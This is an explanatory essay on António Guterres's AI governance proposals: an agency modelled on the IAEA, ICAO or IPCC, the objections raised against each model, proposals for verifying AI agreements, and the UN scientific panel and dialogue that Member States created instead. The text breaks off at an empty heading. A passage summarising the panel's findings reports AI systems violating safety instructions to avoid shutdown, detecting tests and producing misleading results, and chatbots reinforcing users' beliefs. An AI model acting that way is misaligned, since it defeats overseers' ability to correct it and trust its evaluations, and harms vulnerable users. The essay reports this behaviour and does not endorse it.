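# António Guterres on AI governance: an agency modelled on the IAEA, or a panel and a dialogue first

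## What a Secretary-General can do, and how the IAEA, ICAO and IPCC work

António Guterres, a former prime minister of Portugal, has headed the United Nations' staff as Secretary-General since January 2017. He leaves at the end of December 2026.

In 2023 Guterres supported creating an international body to govern artificial intelligence (AI) and named three possible models: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The UN's 193 Member States instead created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI, neither of which has any power to inspect or compel. This section describes the powers of his office and of the three models, so that readers can compare what he proposed with what Member States adopted.

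### The Secretary-General, the General Assembly and the Security Council

*Chapter XV* of the United Nations Charter, the UN's 1945 founding treaty, makes the Secretary-General the organisation's "chief administrative officer". The Secretary-General appoints the staff, reports every year to the General Assembly, carries out the tasks that the UN's main organs assign, and may not take instructions from any government. The Assembly appoints the Secretary-General, but only on the recommendation of the Security Council, so any of the Council's five permanent members can block a candidate. *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (ABC News, 2026) reports that by early December 2026 the Council had held ten secret straw polls without settling on a successor to Guterres. One of the eight candidates, Rafael Grossi, runs the IAEA.

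The office has one explicitly political power, under Article 99 of the UN Charter, which lets a Secretary-General bring to the Security Council any matter that he or she thinks "may threaten the maintenance of international peace and security". According to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2019), Dag Hammarskjöld, Secretary-General from 1953 to 1961, thought the Charter's drafters saw this article, more than any other, as making the job political as well as administrative. But Article 99 only starts a discussion. *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, a reference work, says Secretaries-General have formally used it "sparingly and with caution". Guterres invoked it in December 2023 over the war in Gaza, and the Council met, but the United States vetoed the ceasefire resolution that followed. Otherwise a Secretary-General works by convening governments, commissioning experts and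 making proposals.

States hold the power to decide, and the UN Charter divides it between two organs. In the General Assembly, every Member State has one vote. The Assembly can discuss almost anything, set up subsidiary bodies and control the UN's budget, but it can only make recommendations to governments. The Security Council has fifteen members, and the Member States have agreed in Article 25 to carry out its decisions. Once it finds a threat to the peace, it can order economic sanctions or authorise force. Any such decision needs nine votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States.

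The difference between recommending and deciding corresponds to a wider one in international law, between soft law and treaties. A treaty legally binds the states that ratify it. Soft law consists of norms, codes and declarations that guide conduct without legally binding anyone, and it includes most Assembly resolutions on policy. It can still matter, because governments copy it into their own statutes and critics cite it against those who ignore it.

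A Secretary-General cannot found an agency. Under *Chapter IX* of the United Nations Charter, specialized agencies such as ICAO are created "by intergovernmental agreement", and the UN's role is to "initiate negotiations among the states concerned". Governments then write and ratify a founding treaty, and an agreement with the UN links the new agency to the rest of the system. Guterres acknowledged this limit when he first backed an AI agency in June 2023, telling reporters that "only member states can create it", according to Global News' *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (2023).

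The UN can create a body without a new treaty in two ways. The General Assembly can set one up by resolution, but it cannot give that body a power over states that the Assembly itself lacks. The Security Council can impose inspections on a state, as it did in 1991 when it created a commission to inspect Iraq's weapons programmes, but that took the consent of all five permanent members and followed a war. Outside such cases, Article 2 of the Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state. Regulating a company on a country's own territory would ordinarily be such a matter, so an international inspector needs the government's agreement to enter.

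### The IAEA

The IAEA has its own treaty, the Statute of the IAEA, which opened for signature in October 1956. To take effect, the treaty needed ratification by eighteen states, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, and it met that condition in 1957. UN members that signed in the first ninety days joined by ratifying. Later applicants need a recommendation from the Board of Governors, a 35-country body that oversees the agency's work, and then the approval of the General Conference, where every member has a vote. By June 2023 the agency had 176 members. It reports to the General Assembly and the Security Council but is legally separate from the UN.

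The IAEA's first purpose is to promote nuclear technology. It helps states use the technology for electricity, research and medicine, and it writes safety standards. Its checking role began as a condition of that help. A state that received material or equipment through the agency had to let it confirm that none of this served a military purpose. For anything else in a country's nuclear programme, the agency's Statute allows checks only "at the request of a State", so membership alone does not open a country's plants to inspectors. For most states, the obligation to accept inspections comes from a second treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the agency, as the IAEA explains in an overview of its legal framework. "Safeguards" is the agency's term for outside checks that a state is keeping its promise.

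A safeguards case starts with that agreement, usually a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which the state accepts checks on all of its nuclear material and declares what it has and where. Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, based on a model text that the Board approved in 1997, which requires a longer declaration. The IAEA introduced it so that inspectors could look for undeclared activities as well as confirm declared ones. At the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both in force, 47 had only the comprehensive agreement and four had neither, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*.

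Next, inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. For projects and arrangements under safeguards, the Statute entitles them to "access at all times to all places and data" as necessary to account for the material. Officials of the host state may accompany the inspectors but not delay them. In 2015 the agency had 1,286 facilities and other locations under safeguards, and its inspectors made 2,118 inspections in the field.

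If the inspectors find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board can find the state in non-compliance and call on it to remedy the breach. Under the Statute, the Board must also report the case to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

Iran is the current example. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had failed to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several sites. A year later Iran still had not remedied this. In June 2026 the Board adopted a resolution that listed Iran's failures, including withholding information and access that inspectors needed to verify material it had previously declared (IAEA, 2026). On 9 September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council (bne IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026).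 Iran rejected the legal basis of the decision. The three opponents were Russia, China and Niger (The Express Tribune, 2026).

Nearly fifteen months passed between the finding and the report, and two of the three states that voted against it can veto any Council sanctions. The agency's own penalties are mild. The Board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for its materials back, and the General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. These measures mainly hurt states that depend on the agency's help. The IAEA accordingly describes its safeguards as an early warning and a trigger for responses by others.

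A state can also stay largely or entirely outside the system. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and their safeguards agreements cover only the facilities and materials listed in them, as the IAEA notes in *Legally Bound*. The treaty does not oblige the five states it recognises as nuclear powers to accept safeguards at all, though all five have signed voluntary agreements that let the agency check selected civilian sites, the Arms Control Association explains. The states with the largest arsenals therefore have the lightest safeguards obligations. Any member may also leave the agency by giving written notice.

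An AI agency with the IAEA's powers would therefore need two agreements among states. The first would found the agency. In the second, governments would make specific commitments on AI and accept outside checks on whether they keep them. The second would be harder to get because it would limit what governments or their companies may do.

### ICAO

ICAO also rests on a treaty, the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which 52 states signed in Chicago in December 1944. It took effect once 26 states had ratified it, and nearly every country now belongs. An Assembly of all members elects a smaller Council, which adopts international standards by a two-thirds vote on matters such as pilot licences, airworthiness, air traffic control and accident investigation. A new set of standards takes effect after about three months unless a majority of member states register disapproval. Because no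 parliament has to ratify each set, the rules can keep up with the technology far more easily than a treaty could.

The trade-off for that speed is a weaker obligation on member states. They promise to collaborate toward "the highest practicable degree of uniformity", but under Article 38 of the convention a state that finds a standard impracticable may depart from it if it notifies ICAO immediately. ICAO then tells the other members. States must also publish significant differences from the standards in their official handbooks for airlines and pilots, according to ICAO's page on the rule. The standards fall between a treaty obligation and soft law, because a government may opt out but has a legal duty to disclose that it has done so.

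A government that opts out of ICAO's standards may still find that other countries turn away its airlines, even without an order from ICAO. Member states must recognise each other's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates only if these meet ICAO's minimum standards. An aircraft whose certificate records a shortfall needs permission from each country it enters. Under the convention, the Council also decides disputes between states, subject to appeal. If an airline defies the final decision, the other members have undertaken to close their airspace to it. The Assembly must suspend the voting rights of a state in default. A member can leave on one year's notice.

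The 1944 convention did not provide for regular audits. ICAO added them in 1999 with its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme. Auditors examine whether a country's aviation authority has the laws, trained staff and procedures to supervise its own industry. Inspecting individual airlines remains the government's job. When auditors find a serious safety concern, ICAO publishes it, and other states decide whether to restrict flights from that country.

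### The IPCC

Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme, set up the IPCC in 1988 without a treaty, so governments had nothing to ratify. Resolutions of the two bodies' governing councils define its tasks. Any member of the UN or the WMO may take part, and joining does not commit a government to limit its emissions.

The IPCC's job is to assess published research on climate change. Thousands of experts review the research and summarise what it shows in reports that appear every five to seven years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC* (2008). The IPCC's governing principles (1998) require these reports to be "neutral with respect to policy". They may describe what a policy would probably do, but they do not tell governments to adopt it.

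Governments still have a large part in the IPCC's process. They review the drafts, as do outside experts, and a conclusion becomes the panel's own only when member governments accept it in a plenary meeting. They try to reach consensus, and if they fail, the panel explains the differing views and records them on request. A dissenting government can therefore slow a report down or get its objection into the record. The procedure is slow, but it gives the panel a kind of authority that an academic review lacks. *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, a book chapter on the panel's dual character as a scientific and a governmental body, opens with an IPCC statement that by endorsing its reports, governments "acknowledge the authority of their scientific content". A minister whose government has accepted the findings will find it awkward to dispute them later. The reports don't bind governments to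 act, however, and any duty to cut emissions has to come from separate climate treaties.

### Five functions

Proposals for "a body like the IAEA, ICAO or IPCC" can therefore involve very different powers, depending on which of five functions the body would have. Assessing evidence means establishing what experts know. Setting standards means writing rules or technical requirements for others to follow. Monitoring means regularly collecting information about what states or companies do, often from their own reports. Verification means having an outsider check whether those reports are true and promises are kept. Enforcement means penalizing whoever breaks the rules.

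| Function | IAEA | ICAO | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing evidence | In part: collects and shares technical information | In part: studies air transport and navigation | Yes: its main task |
| Setting standards | Yes, for nuclear safety; binding on a state only where it agrees or takes the agency's help | Yes; a state may depart from a standard if it gives notice | No rules for conduct; publishes methods for counting emissions |
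| Monitoring | Yes: states' declarations and operating records | Yes: notified differences and airline traffic reports | No monitoring of whether states comply |
| Verification | Yes: inspectors, under agreements that states have signed | In part: audits of national aviation authorities | No |
| Enforcement | Weak: can withdraw aid and suspend rights; the Security Council decides on sanctions | Weak: can suspend votes; other states can restrict flights | No |

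## The case for an agency: what Guterres said in June and July 2023

### OpenAI's proposal of May 2023

The best-known proposal for an "IAEA for AI" came from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, cited the founding of the IAEA as a precedent when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023, according to Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. On 22 May he and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever set out the idea in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They used "superintelligence" to mean future systems far more capable than an AI that matches people at most tasks.

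Altman and his colleagues expected the world to eventually need "something like an IAEA" for AI projects above a set threshold of capability or computing power. This international authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they released their products. Altman and his colleagues thought that tracking computing power and energy use might make this workable. Companies would adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily at first, and individual countries would follow.

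OpenAI's proposal went far beyond assessing evidence, since it included standards, verification and some enforcement. It also suited OpenAI, because projects below the threshold would need no licences or audits, and the company placed the systems of 2023 below it. The burden would therefore fall on products that nobody had yet built.

Altman repeated the suggestion in Abu Dhabi on 6 June, as The Star's *OpenAI CEO suggests international agency like UN's nuclear watchdog could oversee AI* (2023) reported. Around that time he attended a meeting of Guterres's senior managers.

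### The press conference of 12 June 2023

Guterres called the press conference to launch a policy brief on disinformation and hate speech online. *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, the UN's transcript of the event, shows that he brought up an AI agency only in reply to a question. Edith Lederer of the Associated Press asked whether the UN should convene governments that September to start a discussion on AI. He answered that he would not compete with a summit that a Member State had already announced. He said he would appoint a scientific advisory board within days and create a separate advisory body on AI later in the year.

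He then said he "would be favourable to the idea" of an AI agency "inspired by" the IAEA, adding that this depended on the initiative of Member States. When a reporter asked him to expand, he gave two reasons: the IAEA was "a very solid, knowledge-based institution", and "even if limited, it has some regulatory functions". He did not mention inspections or a threshold, or say which activities the agency would regulate.

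Guterres supported the idea of a watchdog agency for AI and said he would see one "positively", but he had no plan for one and did not ask governments to start negotiating. Some headlines reported that he was backing a watchdog. VOA's *UN Chief Considering Watchdog Agency for AI* was more accurate in its text, which described him as open to the idea but without authority to act on it, though its headline implied that the decision was his.

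At the same event he argued for much looser regulation. He thought states could agree on binding law for some matters, such as weapons that kill without human control, but in other areas the technology was moving so fast that norms written today "will probably be outdated tomorrow". He wanted "a constant process" in which governments, companies, scientists and civil society would keep revising soft law such as codes of conduct.

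The two ideas are compatible, since an agency could both keep standards up to date and check a few firm commitments. They differ in who can act on them. Guterres planned to issue a code of conduct for online platforms himself, without a General Assembly vote, but creating an agency with the IAEA's powers required a treaty.

He also listed an "Accord on the global governance of AI" among the things the UN would offer, alongside the Global Digital Compact, a planned agreement among Member States on digital technology. A week earlier, in the United Nations' *The Secretary-General remarks at the launch of three policy briefs*, he had said only that his advisory body's options "could include an AI Accord" connected to the Compact. Business Bhutan's *UN Secretary General issues policy briefs* dates that speech to 5 June.

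Member States put their commitments on AI into the Compact, which they adopted in September 2024, and no separate accord followed. A year later, at the launch of the UN's annual dialogue on AI, Guterres called the Compact "the first universal agreement on AI governance". The Compact seems to have taken the accord's place, although he did not say so outright.

### The speech to the Security Council, 18 July 2023

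Five weeks after the press conference, Guterres made a fuller argument at the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI. The United Kingdom held the Council's presidency that month and had made the meeting one of its signature events, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, began with the speed of change. ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, and even the designers of such systems did not know where their work would lead. He warned that terrorists, criminals or states could use AI to cause death and destruction on a vast scale, and that the technical and financial barriers to doing so were low. AI-enabled cyberattacks, he said, were already hitting infrastructure and the UN's own peacekeeping and aid operations. Generative AI, which produces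 text, images and sound, could flood societies with disinformation, and AI systems might also cause security crises by accident. He called the interaction of AI with nuclear weapons and biotechnology "deeply alarming" and noted that AI's creators had themselves warned of catastrophic and even existential risks.

Guterres said that governments had responded to earlier technologies with new rules, treaties and agencies, but that AI would be harder to govern for three reasons. Powerful models were already widely available to the public. AI tools could move around the world "leaving very little trace", unlike nuclear material or chemical and biological agents. And private companies led the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies.

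He then welcomed "calls from some Member States", which he did not name, for a new UN entity. It would help countries benefit from AI, reduce the risks, and "establish and administer internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". It would also gather expertise and make it available to governments, which he said had a "huge skills gap".

In the text on the UN's website, the entity would take inspiration from the IAEA, ICAO "or" the IPCC, while the Council's verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), has "and". Under either wording, Guterres left open which body's powers the new one would have. He spoke of monitoring but not of inspection, verification or penalties, and by calling the mechanisms that the entity would run "internationally-agreed", he left states to settle them. This was a good deal less than OpenAI had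 proposed in May.

As a first step, Guterres planned to convene the Advisory Body, a group of experts who were to report on options for global governance by the end of the year. He launched it that October.

His policy brief *A New Agenda for Peace* (United Nations, 2023), which he described to the Council as forthcoming, was more cautious still. In it, he advised Member States to study the experience of the same three organisations and design an approach suited to AI, including "the possible creation of a new global body" to reduce AI's risks to peace and security while using its benefits for development.

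That sentence is in the body of the text. The box of formal recommendations beneath it has three items on AI: national strategies for responsible use, norms for military applications, and a global framework for overseeing data-driven technology in counter-terrorism. None of them calls for a new body. Guterres raised an AI institution as a possibility and left the next step to governments. In the same brief, he did formally recommend an independent multilateral mechanism to hold states accountable for malicious acts in cyberspace.

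### How the Council answered

None of the Council's fifteen members endorsed the new entity. The most important responses came from the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Russia, all permanent members. The United States and China are also home to most developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

Neither the British nor the American speaker mentioned the entity Guterres had proposed. James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, said the world urgently needed to shape the governance of technologies such as AI, but he proposed building on existing work at UNESCO, the OECD, the G20 and elsewhere. He also pointed to the AI safety summit that Britain planned to host that autumn. The American representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, described voluntary risk guidelines for companies and asked other states to endorse a proposed political declaration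 on military AI. He welcomed further discussion in the Council.

China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, was warmer towards the UN, supporting its "central coordinating role" and saying that many of Guterres's proposals deserved study. He also cited a Chinese policy paper that favours an international mechanism open to all countries. However, he wanted guiding principles first, and each country free to build a governance system that fitted its own conditions. He attacked "exclusive small clubs" of developed countries that obstruct the technological progress of others.

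Russia's Dmitry Polyanskiy rejected the idea, saying, "We are opposed to establishing supranational oversight bodies for AI." He doubted the Council was the right place to discuss AI at all, and thought experts would probably need years to establish what the risks were. Russia also considered it unacceptable for any country to impose its AI rules beyond its borders.

Some elected members were willing to go further than the permanent ones. Ecuador called for a legally binding international framework. Mozambique favoured a treaty to govern and monitor AI if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged. Brazil said only the UN could coordinate AI oversight globally, but it preferred the General Assembly for long-term discussion.

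### The argument for an agency

Guterres never set out a full case for an agency, but his remarks and those of others supply one. It begins with competition, because a government that slows its own companies for safety may lose ground to a rival. It therefore has little reason to slow them unless it can see that the rival is slowing down too. A promise alone does not give it that assurance, but an inspector whom both sides accept might.

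Most governments also lack the means to judge the technology. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the Council at the July meeting that there were no standards, or even best practices, for testing frontier systems for misuse and safety, which gave companies an information advantage over governments. A permanent agency could develop such tests and share the results with countries that could not afford their own laboratory. But Clark did not endorse an agency. He warned that regulation would fail if it started with "grand policy ideas" that lacked effective measurements.

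People outside the industry also supported the comparison with the IAEA. CIRSD, a think tank, counted the AI experts Rumman Chowdhury and Gary Marcus among those who had argued for a similar body.

The IAEA's history suggests that an AI agency could be set up before anyone knows how to inspect AI. Haydn Belfield points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) that states agreed on a model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after the IAEA was founded. He thinks the AI summits and cooperation between national AI safety institutes could eventually lead to an International AI Agency. It would write safeguard standards, spread access to the technology and, in time, carry out inspections. These would cover only the largest data centres and would have to protect trade secrets.

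On this view, an agency can start by offering expertise and shared benefits, which give countries without an AI industry a reason to join, and add inspections once the methods exist. The IAEA precedent is limited, however, because the agency's inspectors check promises that countries made in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and founding an AI agency would not by itself create such promises.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

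In June 2023, Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis, two specialists in security and technology, rejected the comparison with the IAEA, naming both Guterres and Altman. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) explained that nobody can make a nuclear weapon without special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium. These materials give off measurable signatures, so inspectors can detect tiny traces, and controlling them physically keeps a country from building a bomb. AI is essentially software that anyone can copy, and open-source release makes it even harder to contain. They concluded that the IAEA's verification methods would not work for AI.

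Guterres did not dispute Afina and Lewis's premise, since he told the Council himself that AI tools leave little trace. Afina and Lewis did not oppose every international agency, and preferred one that drew on the IPCC, which Guterres had also listed as a model.

Nuclear inspectors have a second advantage. Klyman and Piliero noted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) that a country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, so it can accept a ban on both processes and still generate nuclear power. Civilian and military AI programmes can't be separated this way, because a hospital and an army can use the same model.

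Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, gave the fullest recent version of the criticism in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their production and depends on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML.

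Horowitz and Kahn doubt that this bottleneck will last. Smugglers have reportedly moved advanced chips into China on a large scale despite export controls, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms can achieve more with less computing power. So they too reject one of Guterres's models in favour of another, preferring bodies like ICAO that set standards for widely available technology.

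### Can inspectors verify an AI agreement?

Defenders of verification accept that nobody can count copies of a program. They propose to count the hardware instead, because companies train the most powerful models on very large numbers of specialised chips in big data centres. Although a single smuggled chip is easy to hide, a data centre full of them is hard to hide because it needs a building and a large power supply.

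In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart rated joint monitoring of a data centre's perimeter and entrances as highly feasible and thought it could be ready in under two years. Chips would enter and leave through gates that both parties watched, an arrangement with a precedent in the START nuclear arms treaty. Data centres' existing fences and cameras would probably be enough, provided both parties could monitor them.

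An inspector also has to find sites that a government has not declared. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues suggest combining satellite and infrared images with records from the companies that supply data centres, then inspecting suspect sites. Inspectors could also check a building's design for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

It is harder to establish what the chips are doing than where they are. A draft treaty by Scher and others, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban large-scale training but let companies keep running existing services such as ChatGPT. Operators would declare what their chips were working on. Limits on how fast the chips could exchange data would help inspectors tell training from ordinary use. If the available methods could not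 give enough assurance, the operators would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm in person that they stayed off. Few governments would accept that last resort for an industry they rely on, so the treaty depends heavily on how well the other methods work.

These papers answer part of the criticism by making a reasonable case that inspectors could check a limit on the largest training runs, at least while such runs need large data centres. Baker and colleagues concede that the hardware checks would fail if developers could train effectively across thousands of consumer devices. More efficient algorithms would also weaken the checks, since a dangerous model would need fewer chips and inspectors would have more sites to cover.

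The methods in the papers help much less with models that already exist. Once a developer has published a model, controls at data centres cannot undo its release. Two of the three difficulties that Guterres listed in July 2023 were of this kind, so an agency focused on hardware could restrain the development of new frontier models but not the spread of existing ones. All these methods are also still designs, and none has a record of use under an AI treaty.

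### Whether states would consent

A workable method would still need governments willing to use it. Three days before Guterres's press conference, Stewart (2023) argued in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* that states act together only once they agree that a threat is credible and on how to define it. They had agreed on the danger of nuclear war but not on how AI might cause a catastrophe. New evidence about AI's risks could weaken this objection, but not the one about software.

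Governments may also reject inspectors but accept some other form of checking. Belfield recalls that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War. Each side verified the agreements of the early 1970s with its own satellites, seismographs and intelligence. An early AI agreement between the United States and China might work the same way, without an international agency.

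Altman has moved away from a universal body. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he again said the world might need something like the IAEA, as Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported. By July he was proposing a "US-led international forum" that would set standards, assess risks and share the technology with countries and companies that followed its rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Such a forum could start without the agreement of all 193 Member States. China would also see it as much like the exclusive clubs that Zhang had condemned in the Council.

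## The case for starting small: the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

### The Advisory Body and the question of an agency

An international agency was still a possibility when Guterres launched the Advisory Body on 26 October 2023. The group's terms of reference allowed its second report to recommend the "functions, form, and timelines" of one, and required members to respect existing UN structures and the prerogatives of governments and industry. Guterres did not mention an agency at the launch. He called the group "the starting point" of a global conversation, according to *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, the UN's text of his remarks.

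Guterres chose the 39 members of his High-level Advisory Body on AI, who came from 33 countries, from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. In their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, which the UN published in September 2024, the members decided against recommending an agency for the time being. They thought nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and they had found little interest among Member States in "an expensive new organization". They concentrated on what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

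Governments' willingness to create an agency could change quickly after a serious accident, but the Advisory Body also had doubts about using existing agencies as models. The IAEA's founding bargain dealt with weapons that are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and the Advisory Body's members expected AI weapons to be neither. ICAO was an imperfect model too, because civilian and military uses of general-purpose AI are not as easy to separate as civil and military aviation. The members advised governments to decide which functions they needed before choosing an institution to copy.

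They also pointed to the Financial Action Task Force, which Guterres had not named in 2023. The G7 set it up in 1989, without a treaty, to fight money laundering. Its members review each other's compliance with common standards, and falling short damages a country's reputation. Peer review of this kind is stronger than a scientific panel but weaker than an inspectorate, and Member States did not include it in the bodies they later created.

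The Advisory Body made seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network of training centres, a fund for poorer countries, a framework for training data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. It left open the option of creating an agency later if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. Possible thresholds included the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, the use of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. Its members warned that governments might respond too late if they waited for a threat to emerge, so they suggested that experts keep watch and that the panel commission research on the question.

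The thresholds are loosely worded, and nobody is responsible for declaring that one has been crossed. Member States would have to agree on that themselves, and they might disagree about the evidence as much as they did about the agency.

### From the Global Digital Compact to the resolution of August 2025

Member States took up the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), a draft of the later resolution, notes that the Compact covers only non-military matters.

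Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations over the details, which took another eleven months. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted the final text, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), by consensus. Its main terms are as follows.

| | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Analyse existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Discuss cooperation on AI governance and share experience |
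| Who takes part | 40 experts in a personal capacity; at most two of any nationality or affiliation; no UN employees | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society |
| Time | Three-year terms | Up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York |
| Output | One "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus thematic briefs | A summary by two co-chairs; the 2027 co-chairs also seek "common understandings" on priorities |
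| Money | Existing UN resources and voluntary donations, which must be public | The same |
| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |

The resolution gives neither body the power to make rules, question a company or gain access to a model. Because the panel works from existing research, it depends heavily on what developers and outside researchers choose to publish. Its members must disclose conflicts of interest, and its co-chairs may brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. The Assembly may decide whether to continue either body when it reviews the Compact at the session that opens in September 2027.

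Groups of states valued the resolution for different reasons. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, stressed help with building capacity and said the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" in the talks. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the panel's scientific independence. Both statements are in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Guterres called the decision "a significant step forward" in the UN statement *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms*.

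Funding was a weak point from the start. At a press conference in February 2026, a South African journalist reminded Guterres that the resolution relied on existing resources even though the UN was running out of money. He replied that he was sure donors would pay for a purpose "of global interest" and that Member States had to pay their dues (transcript, *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*).

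### The American objection and the vote on the experts

The United States let the August resolution pass without a vote, although it called for a vote on a different text at the same meeting. But four weeks later, on 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States rejected every attempt by international organisations to control AI centrally or govern it worldwide (Axios, 2025).

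Kratsios argued that broad overregulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes AI more likely to serve "tyranny and conquest", according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. He also dismissed existential risk as an "ideological fixation". CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* connects this to the administration's doubt that AI poses risks large enough to need global rules. The think tank says Washington also has a commercial aim, which is to get other countries to build on American technology and standards.

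In February 2026 Guterres sent the General Assembly his list of 40 experts for the panel, drawn from more than 2,600 applications. The United States asked for a recorded vote. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to return to its core missions "rather than attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against.

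Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian expert, who it said helped manage a leading state-owned bank. Russia, China and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The panel has two American and two Chinese members.

Eight days after the experts' terms began, Kratsios repeated in New Delhi that his government would "totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can regulate anything, so "global governance" does not fit the resolution. The phrase is closer to what Guterres hoped the two bodies would lead to, because by that July he was calling for common standards for frontier AI.

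### What the panel found

The panel first met in person in Madrid in April 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that AI has benefited research and medicine. More than three million researchers use protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold, and radiologists have used AI to detect breast cancer earlier. It also found that AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, were improving fast. The panel cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months.

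Methods for controlling such systems had not kept up. The panel found no scientific guarantee that agents would follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes did not. In laboratory tests, AI systems had violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems were also getting better at recognising when they were being tested and at producing misleading results, which makes good scores harder to trust. The harms the panel listed as already under way included AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, help with cyberattacks, and severe mental health incidents, some fatal, linked to chatbots that reinforced users' beliefs.

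Power over AI was highly concentrated. The United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lacked the expertise to assess frontier models. Dozens of governance instruments already existed, but they were fragmented, and their effectiveness was rarely measured.

The panel also described an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence before they make major decisions but may get it too late to act. This dilemma is awkward for a strategy that puts evidence first. The panel's finding on control also bears on one of the Advisory Body's thresholds for reconsidering an agency, the prospect of uncontrollable systems. The panel did not draw that connection, and its mandate would not have let it recommend an agency. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner,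 Kerry and colleagues, 2026) explains that the co-chairs declined to recommend any policy because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence.

The IPCC needs governments to accept its conclusions, but the AI panel's members decided their report's content themselves, by what they call "broad consensus". They could therefore publish less than five months after their appointment, and governments could not weaken the findings. But because no government has endorsed the findings, ministers can dismiss them more easily.

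### What the Geneva meeting produced

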